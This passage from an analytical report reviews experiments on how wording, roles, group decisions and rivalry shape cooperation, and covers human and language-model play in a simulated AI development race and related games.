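In the stag hunt from the start of the report, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about their lead over the other player always defects, even though mutual cooperation gives both players their highest score.

Few people care only about their lead over a rival, so suppose each player subtracts *w* times the rival's points from their own, where *w* is between 0 and 1. A player then values joint cooperation at 5 − 5*w* and defecting against a cooperator at 3, because the cooperator scores 0. Mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by defecting alone, only while 5 − 5*w* is at least 3, which holds up to *w* = 0.4.

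Cooperation gets harder well before that limit. A player who wrongly distrusts a cooperator loses 2 − 5*w*. One who wrongly trusts a defector gets −3*w* instead of 2 − 2*w*, a loss of 2 + *w*. The threshold belief is the second loss divided by the sum of the two, or (2 + *w*) / (4 − 4*w*), which rises with *w*.

| Weight on the rival's points | Loss from distrusting a cooperator | Loss from trusting a defector | Threshold belief |
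|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 82% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 1 | Distrust gains 3 | 3 | None: defection dominates |

Even a mild taste for winning can thus reduce cooperation considerably, including among players who only want points. Suppose 30 per cent of players aim to win and always defect, and nobody can tell who they are. A player who only wants points still needs at least an even chance of meeting a cooperator for cooperating to break even, so each of the remaining players must be at least 71 per cent likely to cooperate. If 40 per cent of players want to win, the figure is 83 per cent. If half of them do, cooperating can at best break even, even if everyone else always cooperates.

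People who want to win may overestimate how many others do. Kelley and Stahelski (1970) reviewed experiments and surveys from several countries and found that competitive people tend to believe that others are competitive too, while cooperative people expect a mixture. One explanation is that a competitive player provokes even cooperative partners into defending themselves, and so rarely sees them cooperate. Deutsch came to a similar view after years of such experiments. His "crude law of social relations" states that the typical effects of a kind of relationship also tend to produce it. Suspicion, for example, is both a result and a cause of competition.

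Wanting to be ahead changes the game differently from fearing to be behind. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* models players who dislike trailing and take no pleasure in leading. If such a player in the stag hunt minds each point of deficit as much as losing a further point, a lone cooperator, who trails by 3, values the outcome at −3. Wrongly trusting a defector then loses the player 5 points and wrongly distrusting a cooperator still loses 2, so the threshold for cooperating rises to 5/7, about 71 per cent. However much the player hates to trail, the threshold never reaches 100 per cent, because two cooperators finish level. Enough assurance will therefore get this player to cooperate, but no assurance will persuade a player whose wish to lead has passed the 0.4 mark.

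"We must not fall behind" and "we must win" are different goals, even if the same official says both in one speech. A government with the first goal could accept an agreement that both sides can verify, but one with the second would object that the agreement leaves the two sides level.

### A negotiator or a bargainer

Many descriptions of a situation assign people roles, and a role brings its own ideas of what counts as doing well. Eriksson and Strimling recount that in Eiser and Bhavnani's experiment, players cooperated more as international negotiators than as economic bargainers. No one told either group to win, so the difference came from wording alone, as in the Wall Street Game.

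The direction of this effect may be surprising, since one might expect people who imagine themselves as states to be more suspicious. A plausible explanation is that a negotiator succeeds by reaching an agreement, while a bargainer succeeds by getting a good price. The date may also matter, because the best-known international negotiations in 1974 were the arms talks between Washington and Moscow, which had produced a treaty two years earlier. Players asked today to imagine themselves as the United States and China might think of different examples.

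Pillutla and Chen (1999), in *Social norms and cooperation in social dilemmas*, found that people competed more when a dilemma concerned an investment than when it concerned a contribution to a social event, which supports the economic half of the contrast. The evidence on the international half is thinner. Orwant and Orwant (1970) found that players cooperated more when a game came with a real-life story than when they saw only the numbers, so stories about conflict do not always make people more combative.

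### Groups and the people who speak for them

The experiments described so far mostly used individuals, but governments and companies are groups. *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, combined 130 comparisons of interactions between individuals with interactions between groups, all in situations where the parties had reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive than individuals.

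Acting for a group differs from a strict framing effect because it changes who makes the decision, who hears it discussed and who shares in the result. Experimenters usually scale the payoffs so that each member of a group stands to earn what a lone player would. No one tells the groups to win, but their objective seems to change anyway when people decide as a group.

Wildschut and colleagues attribute the difference to fear and greed, which they think are both stronger between groups. Groups expect other groups to be aggressive, so trusting them seems foolish. Members also support each other in acting selfishly, and each can feel that the selfish choice was made for the others' sake. A lone player who exploits a partner has neither that support nor that excuse, and the partner knows exactly whom to blame.

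Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1990), in *Individual-Group Discontinuity as a Function of Fear and Greed*, separated the two motives by letting players withdraw. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, mutual defection gives each side 1. Suppose either side can also withdraw, which gives both sides 2. A side that defected only because it feared the other would now do better to withdraw. Defecting has a higher expected payoff than withdrawing only for a side that sees more than a one in four chance that the other will cooperate, and such a side is hoping to exploit the other. The experimenters found signs of both motives in the groups.

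In the meta-analysis, the difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when members made one joint decision instead of deciding separately, and when the two sides could talk freely. Communication helped Deutsch's players, and talk between individuals tends to build trust, but a group that hears a friendly message can discuss afterwards whether to take advantage of it. The difference was smaller when the opponent was programmed to return whatever it received. If each side knows that the other will answer in kind, it has less to gain from greed and less reason to fear being exploited.

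This helps to explain an early null result. Keiffer and Deutsch compared individuals with teams of three in a prisoner's dilemma, giving teams a minute to agree on each choice. The teams defected somewhat more often and were somewhat more willing to exploit an opponent they expected to cooperate, but neither difference was statistically significant. The analysis included six teams and six individuals for each opposing strategy. All the opponents were programmes, one of which reciprocated cooperation, and the two sides could not talk. Later evidence suggests that groups and individuals should differ least when playing under such conditions.

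Groups can also learn to cooperate. In Kagel and McGee's (2016) *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, people played several series of rounds, either alone or in teams of two. The teams began by cooperating much less than the individuals, as the psychologists would have predicted, but soon overtook them. Recordings of the teams' discussions showed members working out that both sides would earn more by cooperating, and that the other team had probably realized this too. Discussion helps a group justify a selfish choice in a single encounter, but it helps the group see the value of cooperation when there are many encounters. If AI development resembles a game between groups, cooperation would depend heavily on whether rivals expect to keep meeting or expect one decisive round.

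States and companies mostly deal with each other through leaders, so it matters whether a leader behaves like an individual or like the group. Pinter and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, found that leaders who were accountable to their group competed more than individuals did. Among leaders who were not accountable, those prone to guilt competed no more than individuals. Accountability to one's own side, usually thought a virtue in a leader, here made it harder to reach an agreement with the other side.

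An audience can have a similar effect. In *Individual Behavior and Group Membership* (2007), Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini sorted people into groups and had them play against members of other groups. Group membership alone made no difference to how people played. But players were more aggressive when members of their own group watched or shared in the winnings, and they tended to give way when playing in front of their opponent's group. This weakens the claim that calling two populations "us" and "them" is enough to set them against each other. It also suggests that politicians are most likely to take a hard line on AI when they speak to a domestic audience, whatever words they use.

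### Bankers and their profession

A role may also influence people when something reminds them of the part they play at work. Habits of mind seem to carry over from one situation to another. Ockenfels and Schier had people estimate how others had behaved in five games. Some considered stag hunts, in which the players' interests line up. Others considered trust games, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who would profit from betrayal. Both groups then played a different game, a stag hunt in which cooperating was the better choice only for someone at least 60 per cent confident that the other player would cooperate. In that game, 74 per cent of those who had considered stag hunts cooperated, against 45 per cent of those who had considered trust games.

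The instructions used the same neutral language throughout, and players received no feedback from the earlier games. In a companion experiment, people who had played trust games expected 59 per cent of others to cooperate in a stag hunt, while those who had played stag hunts expected 81 per cent to do so. So the incentives of one game framed the next. An occupation that rewards outdoing others could have the same effect for much longer.

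Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, studied 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing beforehand which side would earn 20 dollars on each toss. Before the tosses, some answered questions about their job and others about everyday matters such as television. Those asked about everyday matters reported winning 51.6 per cent of tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reports. Those asked about their job reported winning 58.2 per cent, a gap that luck alone would produce only a few times in a hundred. Reminding employees in other industries of their work did not make them less honest.

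The payment rule was also competitive. Bankers received their winnings only if they reported at least as much as a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial, a condition the researchers intended to imitate competition in banking. Both groups faced that rule, so it can't explain the gap between them. The wording of a few questions affected how far people would go to meet the same objective. The rule may still be part of why the reminder worked, if thinking about the job led people to take the contest seriously.

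Later work did not confirm that bankers in general react this way. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the test with a larger sample that included more than 700 bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding these bankers of their profession did not make them significantly more dishonest. The team's preferred explanation is that banks and countries differ in what their bankers take the job to stand for. If so, the first experiment measured the culture of one bank, and the meaning of "banker" varies, as the meaning of "community" did in Switzerland and Germany.

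Cohn and his co-authors replied that the banks in such research are not a random sample. A bank has to agree before anyone can test its staff, and managers who expect bad results can refuse. The objection is fair, but it makes the first bank as hard to generalise from as the later ones.

Coin tossing also involves no partner or rival. A banker who lies takes money from the researchers, so even if the original effect is real, it shows only that a professional role can make people less honest. Another experiment would be needed to show that the same role makes them less willing to cooperate. Running it on an AI company's staff, with and without a reminder of whom they work for, would require the company's permission.

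## People playing a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them as heads of rival companies in a technological race. Formal models of such races had predicted that competition would tempt people into unsafe development, but few experiments had tested this with real players.

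In each round, both players simultaneously chose between two buttons, SAFE and UNSAFE. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe development by 1.5. The choices also earned points immediately. Players got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company with the most steps at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.

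Choosing Unsafe brought a risk of a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Under the 60 per cent cap, someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk. A setback wiped out all the player's points from the race, but only a winner or a tied player could suffer one, so a loser kept their round earnings no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe. The prize was worth £2, on top of a £2 fee for about 20 minutes. After every round, both players could see each other's choices, points, risk and progress.

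### What the race pays

Suppose each player picks one option and sticks to it for the expected nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe each collect 1 point a round and half the prize, for a total of 9 + 50 = 59 points at no risk. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival collects 2.4 points a round and the whole prize, for a total of 121.6 points, but loses everything with a probability equal to the cap. The Safe rival collects 0.6 points a round and no prize, for a total of 5.4 points. Two players who always choose Unsafe each collect 68 points, before accounting for the risk of a setback.

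| Cap on the risk | Both always Safe | Lone Unsafe player | Both always Unsafe | Lone Safe player | Threshold belief for choosing Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109.4 | 61.2 each | 5.4 | None: Unsafe dominates |
| 60% | 59 each | 48.6 | 27.2 each | 5.4 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 each | 12.2 | 6.8 each | 5.4 | 3% |

Fernández Domingos and Han derive the payoffs, but the threshold beliefs are not in their paper and come from applying the earlier stag hunt formula to those payoffs. At the 60 per cent cap, a player loses 21.8 points by wrongly trusting an Unsafe rival and 10.4 by wrongly distrusting a Safe one, so the player needs to be 68 per cent sure that the rival will stay Safe to justify playing Safe. At the 90 per cent cap, the losses are 1.4 and 46.8 points, so 3 per cent is enough.

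The type of game changes with the danger of going fast, even though the competition stays the same. At the 10 per cent cap there is no social dilemma, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. With a cap between about 13 and 51 per cent, the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe is a prisoner's dilemma. From there up to 92 per cent, it is a stag hunt.

Real players, however, could mix the two options. In a nine-round race under the 90 per cent cap, each Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to the risk. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins by half a step. It brings 110.4 points with a 90 per cent chance of keeping them, an average of 99.4, compared with 59 for staying level. The next table extends this calculation to rivals who choose Unsafe more often. These figures again follow from the rules and are not in the paper.

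| Rival's Unsafe choices, out of nine | Player makes one fewer | Player makes the same number | Player makes one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 59.0 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 48.8 | 78.7 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 37.8 | 57.2 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 26.0 | 34.9 |
| 8 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

Against a rival who chooses Unsafe seven times or fewer, the best reply is to choose it once more than they do. If both players do this, they stay level while the risk keeps rising, and their expected payoff falls from 59 points towards 13. Falling behind is the better choice only when the rival chooses Unsafe almost every time, because the loser faces no setback. So two Safe players gain nothing by switching to Unsafe for the whole race at the higher caps, but each can gain a lot by choosing it just often enough to get ahead.

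Copying the rival's previous move removes some of this temptation. If a player chooses Unsafe once, in the first round, a copier does the same in the second, the race ends in a tie, and the first player expects about 53 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four fixed strategies and found that starting Safe and then copying was the only stable one at the 90 per cent cap, while always choosing Safe was not stable at any of the three caps. They did not include a strategy of waiting to choose Unsafe. A player who stays Safe until round five, the first round in which the race can end, and chooses Unsafe once there can expect about 61 points against a copier, because the race may end before the copier can respond.

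### What the players did

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round onwards.

The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

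The null result makes more sense if players were trying to stay a step ahead than if they were playing the stag hunt in the first table. In the stag hunt, the higher cap should have made Safe play much easier, because it cut the threshold belief from 68 per cent to 3 per cent. But a single Unsafe choice against a Safe rival is worth 103 points at the 60 per cent cap and 99 at the 90 per cent cap, so the incentive to make it is almost the same. It is also possible that few players worked any of this out, since the prize was only £2.

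After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with the 10 per cent cap, whose players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other two groups is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 for each). But the three groups played at different times and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the cap no longer had a significant effect.

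They then looked for patterns that they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round had a coefficient of about 0.6 for players who had themselves just chosen Safe. This multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. The estimate was higher for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

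The effect of position in the race was less clear. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was a full step ahead had about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe than one who was level. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that averaged over all situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though that could be chance.

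The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to unsafe development, has weaker support than the finding that people match their rival. This is partly because steps in the race depend only on past choices, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. A lead therefore reflects a player's habits as well as their position, and a regression cannot easily separate the two.

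Even the finding that players matched their rival's last move is less certain than it first looks. In the kind of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.28, less than half as large, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own baseline, so two players who had settled into choosing Unsafe together would raise their pair's baseline, leaving less for the rival's last move to explain. The researchers describe all these findings as exploratory and note that the regressions show associations, not causal effects, because everything that happened earlier in a race influenced both players' later moves.

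The two researchers also modelled a population of players who imitate whoever earns more. With strong imitation, the model predicts that Unsafe play nearly disappears at the 90 per cent cap, where copiers who start Safe take over. Real players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. To fit their behaviour, the researchers had to assume much weaker imitation and more random choice, so the fitted model describes people who respond only loosely to payoffs.

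The instructions told all the players that they were in a technological race, called the other player the competitor, and promised "technological supremacy" to whoever took the most steps. The results are evidence of how people respond to a rival's conduct and, more weakly, to being ahead or behind. They do not show how the word "race" affected play, because nobody played the same game without it. The button names may have mattered as well, since some people who would press B will hesitate to press UNSAFE. Another team could test whether the name matters by keeping the payoffs and calling the game a joint project for half the pairs.

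If the name does matter in a race like this one, it most likely matters in the first round, when players haven't yet seen how their rival behaves. In the Wall Street Game, the name already affected choices in that round. In the AI race, people who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this link was also only borderline significant in the fullest regression (p < 0.1). A name that made people start more aggressively could therefore have a lasting effect through copying, even if players forgot the name after a few rounds.

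The race also leaves out much of what worries people about AI. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, whereas a serious AI accident could harm rivals and bystanders too. The loser is safe, so a cautious player can protect themselves by trailing, but no government that fears a powerful rival would feel protected by falling behind. The race also has only two players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended it to as many as five, but its players were language models.

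### Intelligence Rising

Participants in that experiment made their choices alone, for small sums, by picking one of two buttons. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act for governments and companies and can try almost anything. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games, nearly 200 hours of play, that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

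The teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn stands for two years. In a turn, a team decides how to divide its research effort and can take two actions it makes up itself, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research. It may keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some other conditions everybody loses. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", a system that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

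Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk or work on it. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks and, in four cases, AI companies. Those groups usually had 8 to 12 players, with two or three to a team. In at least 39 games, some players worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so.

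When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. Teams tended to form national blocs, and the Chinese government and its company often sat and planned together without being told to. Many teams secretly engaged in bad behaviour that they publicly condemned. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing first. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement.

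In almost every game, the facilitators offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Many of the players knew about AI risk, and in nearly every game at least one team had argued for safety. Competitive pressure may have overridden what they knew and believed, but they also had less reason to wait in a game. Waiting meant that the afternoon would end without the players finding out what would have happened, and a team that deployed a dangerous system lost nothing except the game. Some players did agree to pause before the final stage, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that such pauses often led to better outcomes.

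Facilitated games are weaker evidence than experiments, mainly because they have no comparison group. Every team in every session had rivals and its own way of winning, so the games cannot show what the same people would have done with only a shared goal. Deutsch's players cooperated far less when he told them to win, and groups generally compete more than individuals do. *Intelligence Rising* has both conditions, so some racing was to be expected whatever the game's subject.

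The designers also built some of the results into the rules. They deliberately set the game up so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator makes it pass extra checks that represent Congress or the courts. These checks partly explain why Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China coordinates its companies more easily. The facilitator may also influence whether treaties hold, because in some games they privately ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, which could give the idea to players who hadn't thought of cheating. This can't fully explain the broken treaties, though, since the offer to delay deployment was just as explicit and nobody accepted it.

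The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. They regularly compared notes, so their impressions are not independent. The players came mostly from Europe and North America, so the paper's description of Chinese teams as steadier and more careful about safety than American ones reflects how Western players imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and add that players who were more confident in a role did not seem to play it more accurately.

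Unlike a two-button experiment, the games can show how agreements fail when people are free to invent them. Negotiations often began only when one side was close to finishing, with little time left in the session to work out terms. Fear of what the winner would do afterwards was a recurring obstacle. The facilitators came to think that a promise to respect other states' autonomy was often necessary for a good outcome, because without it the side that was behind had a reason to attack. Nobody in the games found a convincing way to guarantee such a promise.

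A later session in Paris shows that a plea for cooperation may achieve little once players accept that the stakes are enormous. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers took part. Within an hour the American team had cut off China's supply of chips, and the moderator ruled that this made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When no team spent anything on safety research, he warned that a catastrophe was only a matter of time and that the world might stand a chance if the teams worked together, but they kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a system without being sure it was safe, and the system wiped out humanity.

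Both sides in that session believed that winning the race would bring immense power, a belief that can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Gruetzemacher, who moderated, told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a more visceral sense of how quickly things can go wrong. That aim is reasonable for a teaching exercise, but a moderator who hopes to convey danger is poorly placed to measure how often it arises.

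Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop their own games so that people can compare the results. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of games about the arrival of human-level AI, run by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The format differs too much for a direct comparison, because participants discuss how the United States should respond to a crisis, in a meeting chaired by someone playing the National Security Advisor, and have no rival team to race against.

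Gruetzemacher also told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that safety can sometimes get priority in the games if players treat it as part of national security. The paper is more guarded. It recommends that states give AI that kind of priority, "though not necessarily framed as such". No one has compared games that use the security frame with games that do not. The frame could plausibly persuade a government to spend more on safety while making rivals more suspicious of its motives.

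## Language models given the same games in different words

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now advise people on decisions and, as software agents, carry out some of them. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring how AI could support judgement in a crisis, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Social scientists also use the models as stand-ins for human players. If a change of wording alters what a model does, it could change the advice or action a user gets, and it could mislead a researcher who assumes people would respond the same way.

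### The AI race with models as players

Pham and colleagues had seven models play the simulated AI race under the same rules, prize and caps on the risk of a setback as in the human experiment. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. In the table, the rates for each cap cover whole races for models and the second round onward for people. The last column shows the effect of a persona, a sentence in a model's instructions that describes what kind of actor it should be.

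| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Unsafe under the 10% cap | Unsafe under the 90% cap | Rise from most cautious to boldest persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 50.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Not reported | Not reported | 61.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Almost always | Almost never | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 57% | 98.2 points |
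| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | Not applicable |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 54% | 62.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 84% | 63% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 70% | Not tested |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but matching an average is weak evidence that a model plays like people. Under each cap, individual people ranged from almost never choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing it, while most models stayed within a narrow range. The team also grouped all 760 players by the similarity of their move sequences in the first five rounds. People appeared in all eleven groups, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three groups in which most moves were Safe.

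Some of that uniformity probably comes from the design. People tend to match a rival's Unsafe choice, and they played strangers, so a cautious person could meet a reckless one and change course. A cautious model played a copy of itself, so its opponent was cautious too.

Claude Opus 5 responded to the caps much more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. That is the better plan for two players who each pick one option for the whole race.

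### A persona against the payoffs

The team adapted six risk personas from the scale of gambles used to measure the human players' attitude to risk. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by at least 50.5 points in every model tested. The largest rise was 98.3 points, in GPT-5.6 Terra, which was not one of the seven models in the main comparison.

These effects are very large compared with those of the caps. Raising the cap from 10 to 90 per cent makes going fast nine times as dangerous, yet it moved the Unsafe rates of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano by no more than 3 points. The persona, one sentence about the company's executive that changed no payoff, moved them by 50.5 and 98.2 points. The two effects were closer for Gemini 3 Flash, at 46 points for the cap and 63 for the persona. The comparison is rough because the persona figures come from a separate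 set of races, but the difference for the two small OpenAI models is too big for that to matter.

Pham and colleagues contrast the personas with people's own attitude to risk. They grouped people by the gamble each had picked before the race, and every group averaged between 49 and 62 per cent Unsafe choices. But the gamble measured an attitude people already had, whereas a persona tells a model how to act. Deutsch's experiment is a better human parallel, because its players were also given instructions. Those told to look after each other cooperated 76 percentage points more often than those told to win, which makes the models look less peculiar. The personas show that models do as their instructions suggest, and Pham and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that a model has its own attitude to risk.

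In races with three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 3 per cent of the time under the cautious personas and about 99 per cent under the bold ones, and its place in the race made little difference. GPT-5-nano without a persona chose Unsafe more often when it was trailing (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent). Under the bold personas, Unsafe was more common among leaders, probably because a company that keeps choosing Unsafe ends up in front. The human finding about falling behind is also harder to interpret because choices affect position.

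Of the personas that Pham and colleagues describe, two executives come closest to race framing. One believes that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and the other believes that firms gain only at each other's expense. The paper reports how the risk personas changed play but gives no results for this pair, even in the appendix. Testing the pair would take little extra work, since all the races already ran on the same engine.

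### What a failed comprehension test rules out

A model can return a valid move without following the game. To test for this, the team asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 41 kinds of question and collected 685 answers. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly reconstructed the current state of a race only 37 per cent of the time, worked out the state after another move 22 per cent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time.

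The same model then played the race under eight different cover stories, with the letters P and Q in place of "Safe" and "Unsafe". With a story about technology it never chose Unsafe, whatever the cap, and with other stories it chose Unsafe up to about 33 per cent of the time. Six of the stories produced different play from an abstract version of the game when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. A real response to the story should not depend on which letter stands for Safe, so this does not look like a framing effect. The model also updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time in this part of the study.

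Pham and colleagues therefore treat the result as a response to the prompt (the text given to the model) and do not claim that the model understood the race. This caution applies less clearly to their other results, because they ran the full test only on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini models may or may not follow the game, though Opus 5's sharp response to the caps suggests that it at least registered the risk.

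### Stories with numbers and without

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests wording more directly, with a larger set of games. It contains 1,535 short scenarios, written with the help of GPT-5.1, each built on the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival state makes the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma about an AI arms race, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to press ahead and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits.

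Across all the scenarios, 15 models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas the average was 47 per cent, with scores from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these models have since been superseded, so the individual scores are out of date, but the effect of presentation is more likely to hold for newer models.

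Cobben and colleagues presented the games as a story, as a story with numerical payoffs, and as numbers alone. Adding numbers to the story made models more likely to play as game theory predicts for selfish players. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken (where each side wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does), this kind of play rose by 7.7 points on average, and choices of the socially best outcome fell by 10.6. When given only the numbers, models chose mutual defection in 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas.

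The averages describe few of the models well. Socially best choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more cooperative. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation could not have fallen much in the prisoner's dilemma, where it had reached the best joint outcome only 9 per cent of the time to begin with.

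The team thinks that visible numbers prompt more self-interested reasoning. In the reasoning that four of the models wrote out, talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 points more common before bad joint outcomes than before good ones. But a model that cooperates in the story and defects once it sees the numbers may have had the same goal throughout and only changed its estimate of the payoffs. The minister's story mentions public fear, moral cost and accidental escalation, and a reader has to guess how much each is worth, whereas a payoff of 7 or −4 fixes the value and implies that nothing has been left out. The comparison therefore isolates framing less well than the Wall Street Game, where everyone saw the same numbers.

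Rapoport and Chammah's human pairs cooperated less when they could not see the payoff table, the opposite of the models' result. Those pairs played many rounds and the models played one, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a researcher who had tested only models would have wrongly predicted that hiding the table would make people cooperate more.

The same study also found that adding text about a trusted mediator who recommends a move to each side raised socially best outcomes by 31 points, the most of five interventions. But reassurance can make outcomes worse. In Chicken, telling models that the two sides had signed contracts raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6 to 38 per cent, and telling them that the two sides had exchanged messages raised it to 26 per cent. If the other side is sure to give way, the best reply in Chicken is to hold firm, and both models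 drew that conclusion at once. The same assurance would have helped in a stag hunt, so whether it is wise to announce one's own restraint depends on the game.

### Bullet points and moral words

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described at the start of this report. Every model received the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. They changed only the persona's layout, writing it as a paragraph, bullet points or a small table, and ran each version 30 times.

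GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of its choices when given the paragraph and in 23.0 per cent when given the bullet points. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate fell by 77.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 35.7, while DeepSeek V3.2's barely changed. An earlier paper on the same games, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reported a gap of 76 points for GPT-5.2.

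The versions are worded differently, but emphasis alone can't explain the drop in cooperation with the list, and nobody has a better explanation yet. The list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, which a reader might take as a stronger instruction to compete than the paragraph, where "staying competitive" comes at the end of a sentence about gaining an advantage. But the table also gives the phrase its own line, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much with the table as with the paragraph.

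Much of the effect comes from two copies reacting to each other. Switching from the paragraph to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four programmed opponents, compared with 75 when it played itself. One early defection can lead the other copy to retaliate, and both may then keep defecting. Self-play can also hide an effect. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation against the programmed opponents by an average of 59 points, and it took advantage of one that always cooperated. Yet two copies given the table cooperated almost all the time. GPT-5.2's cooperation depended at least as much on its opponent as on how the game was presented.

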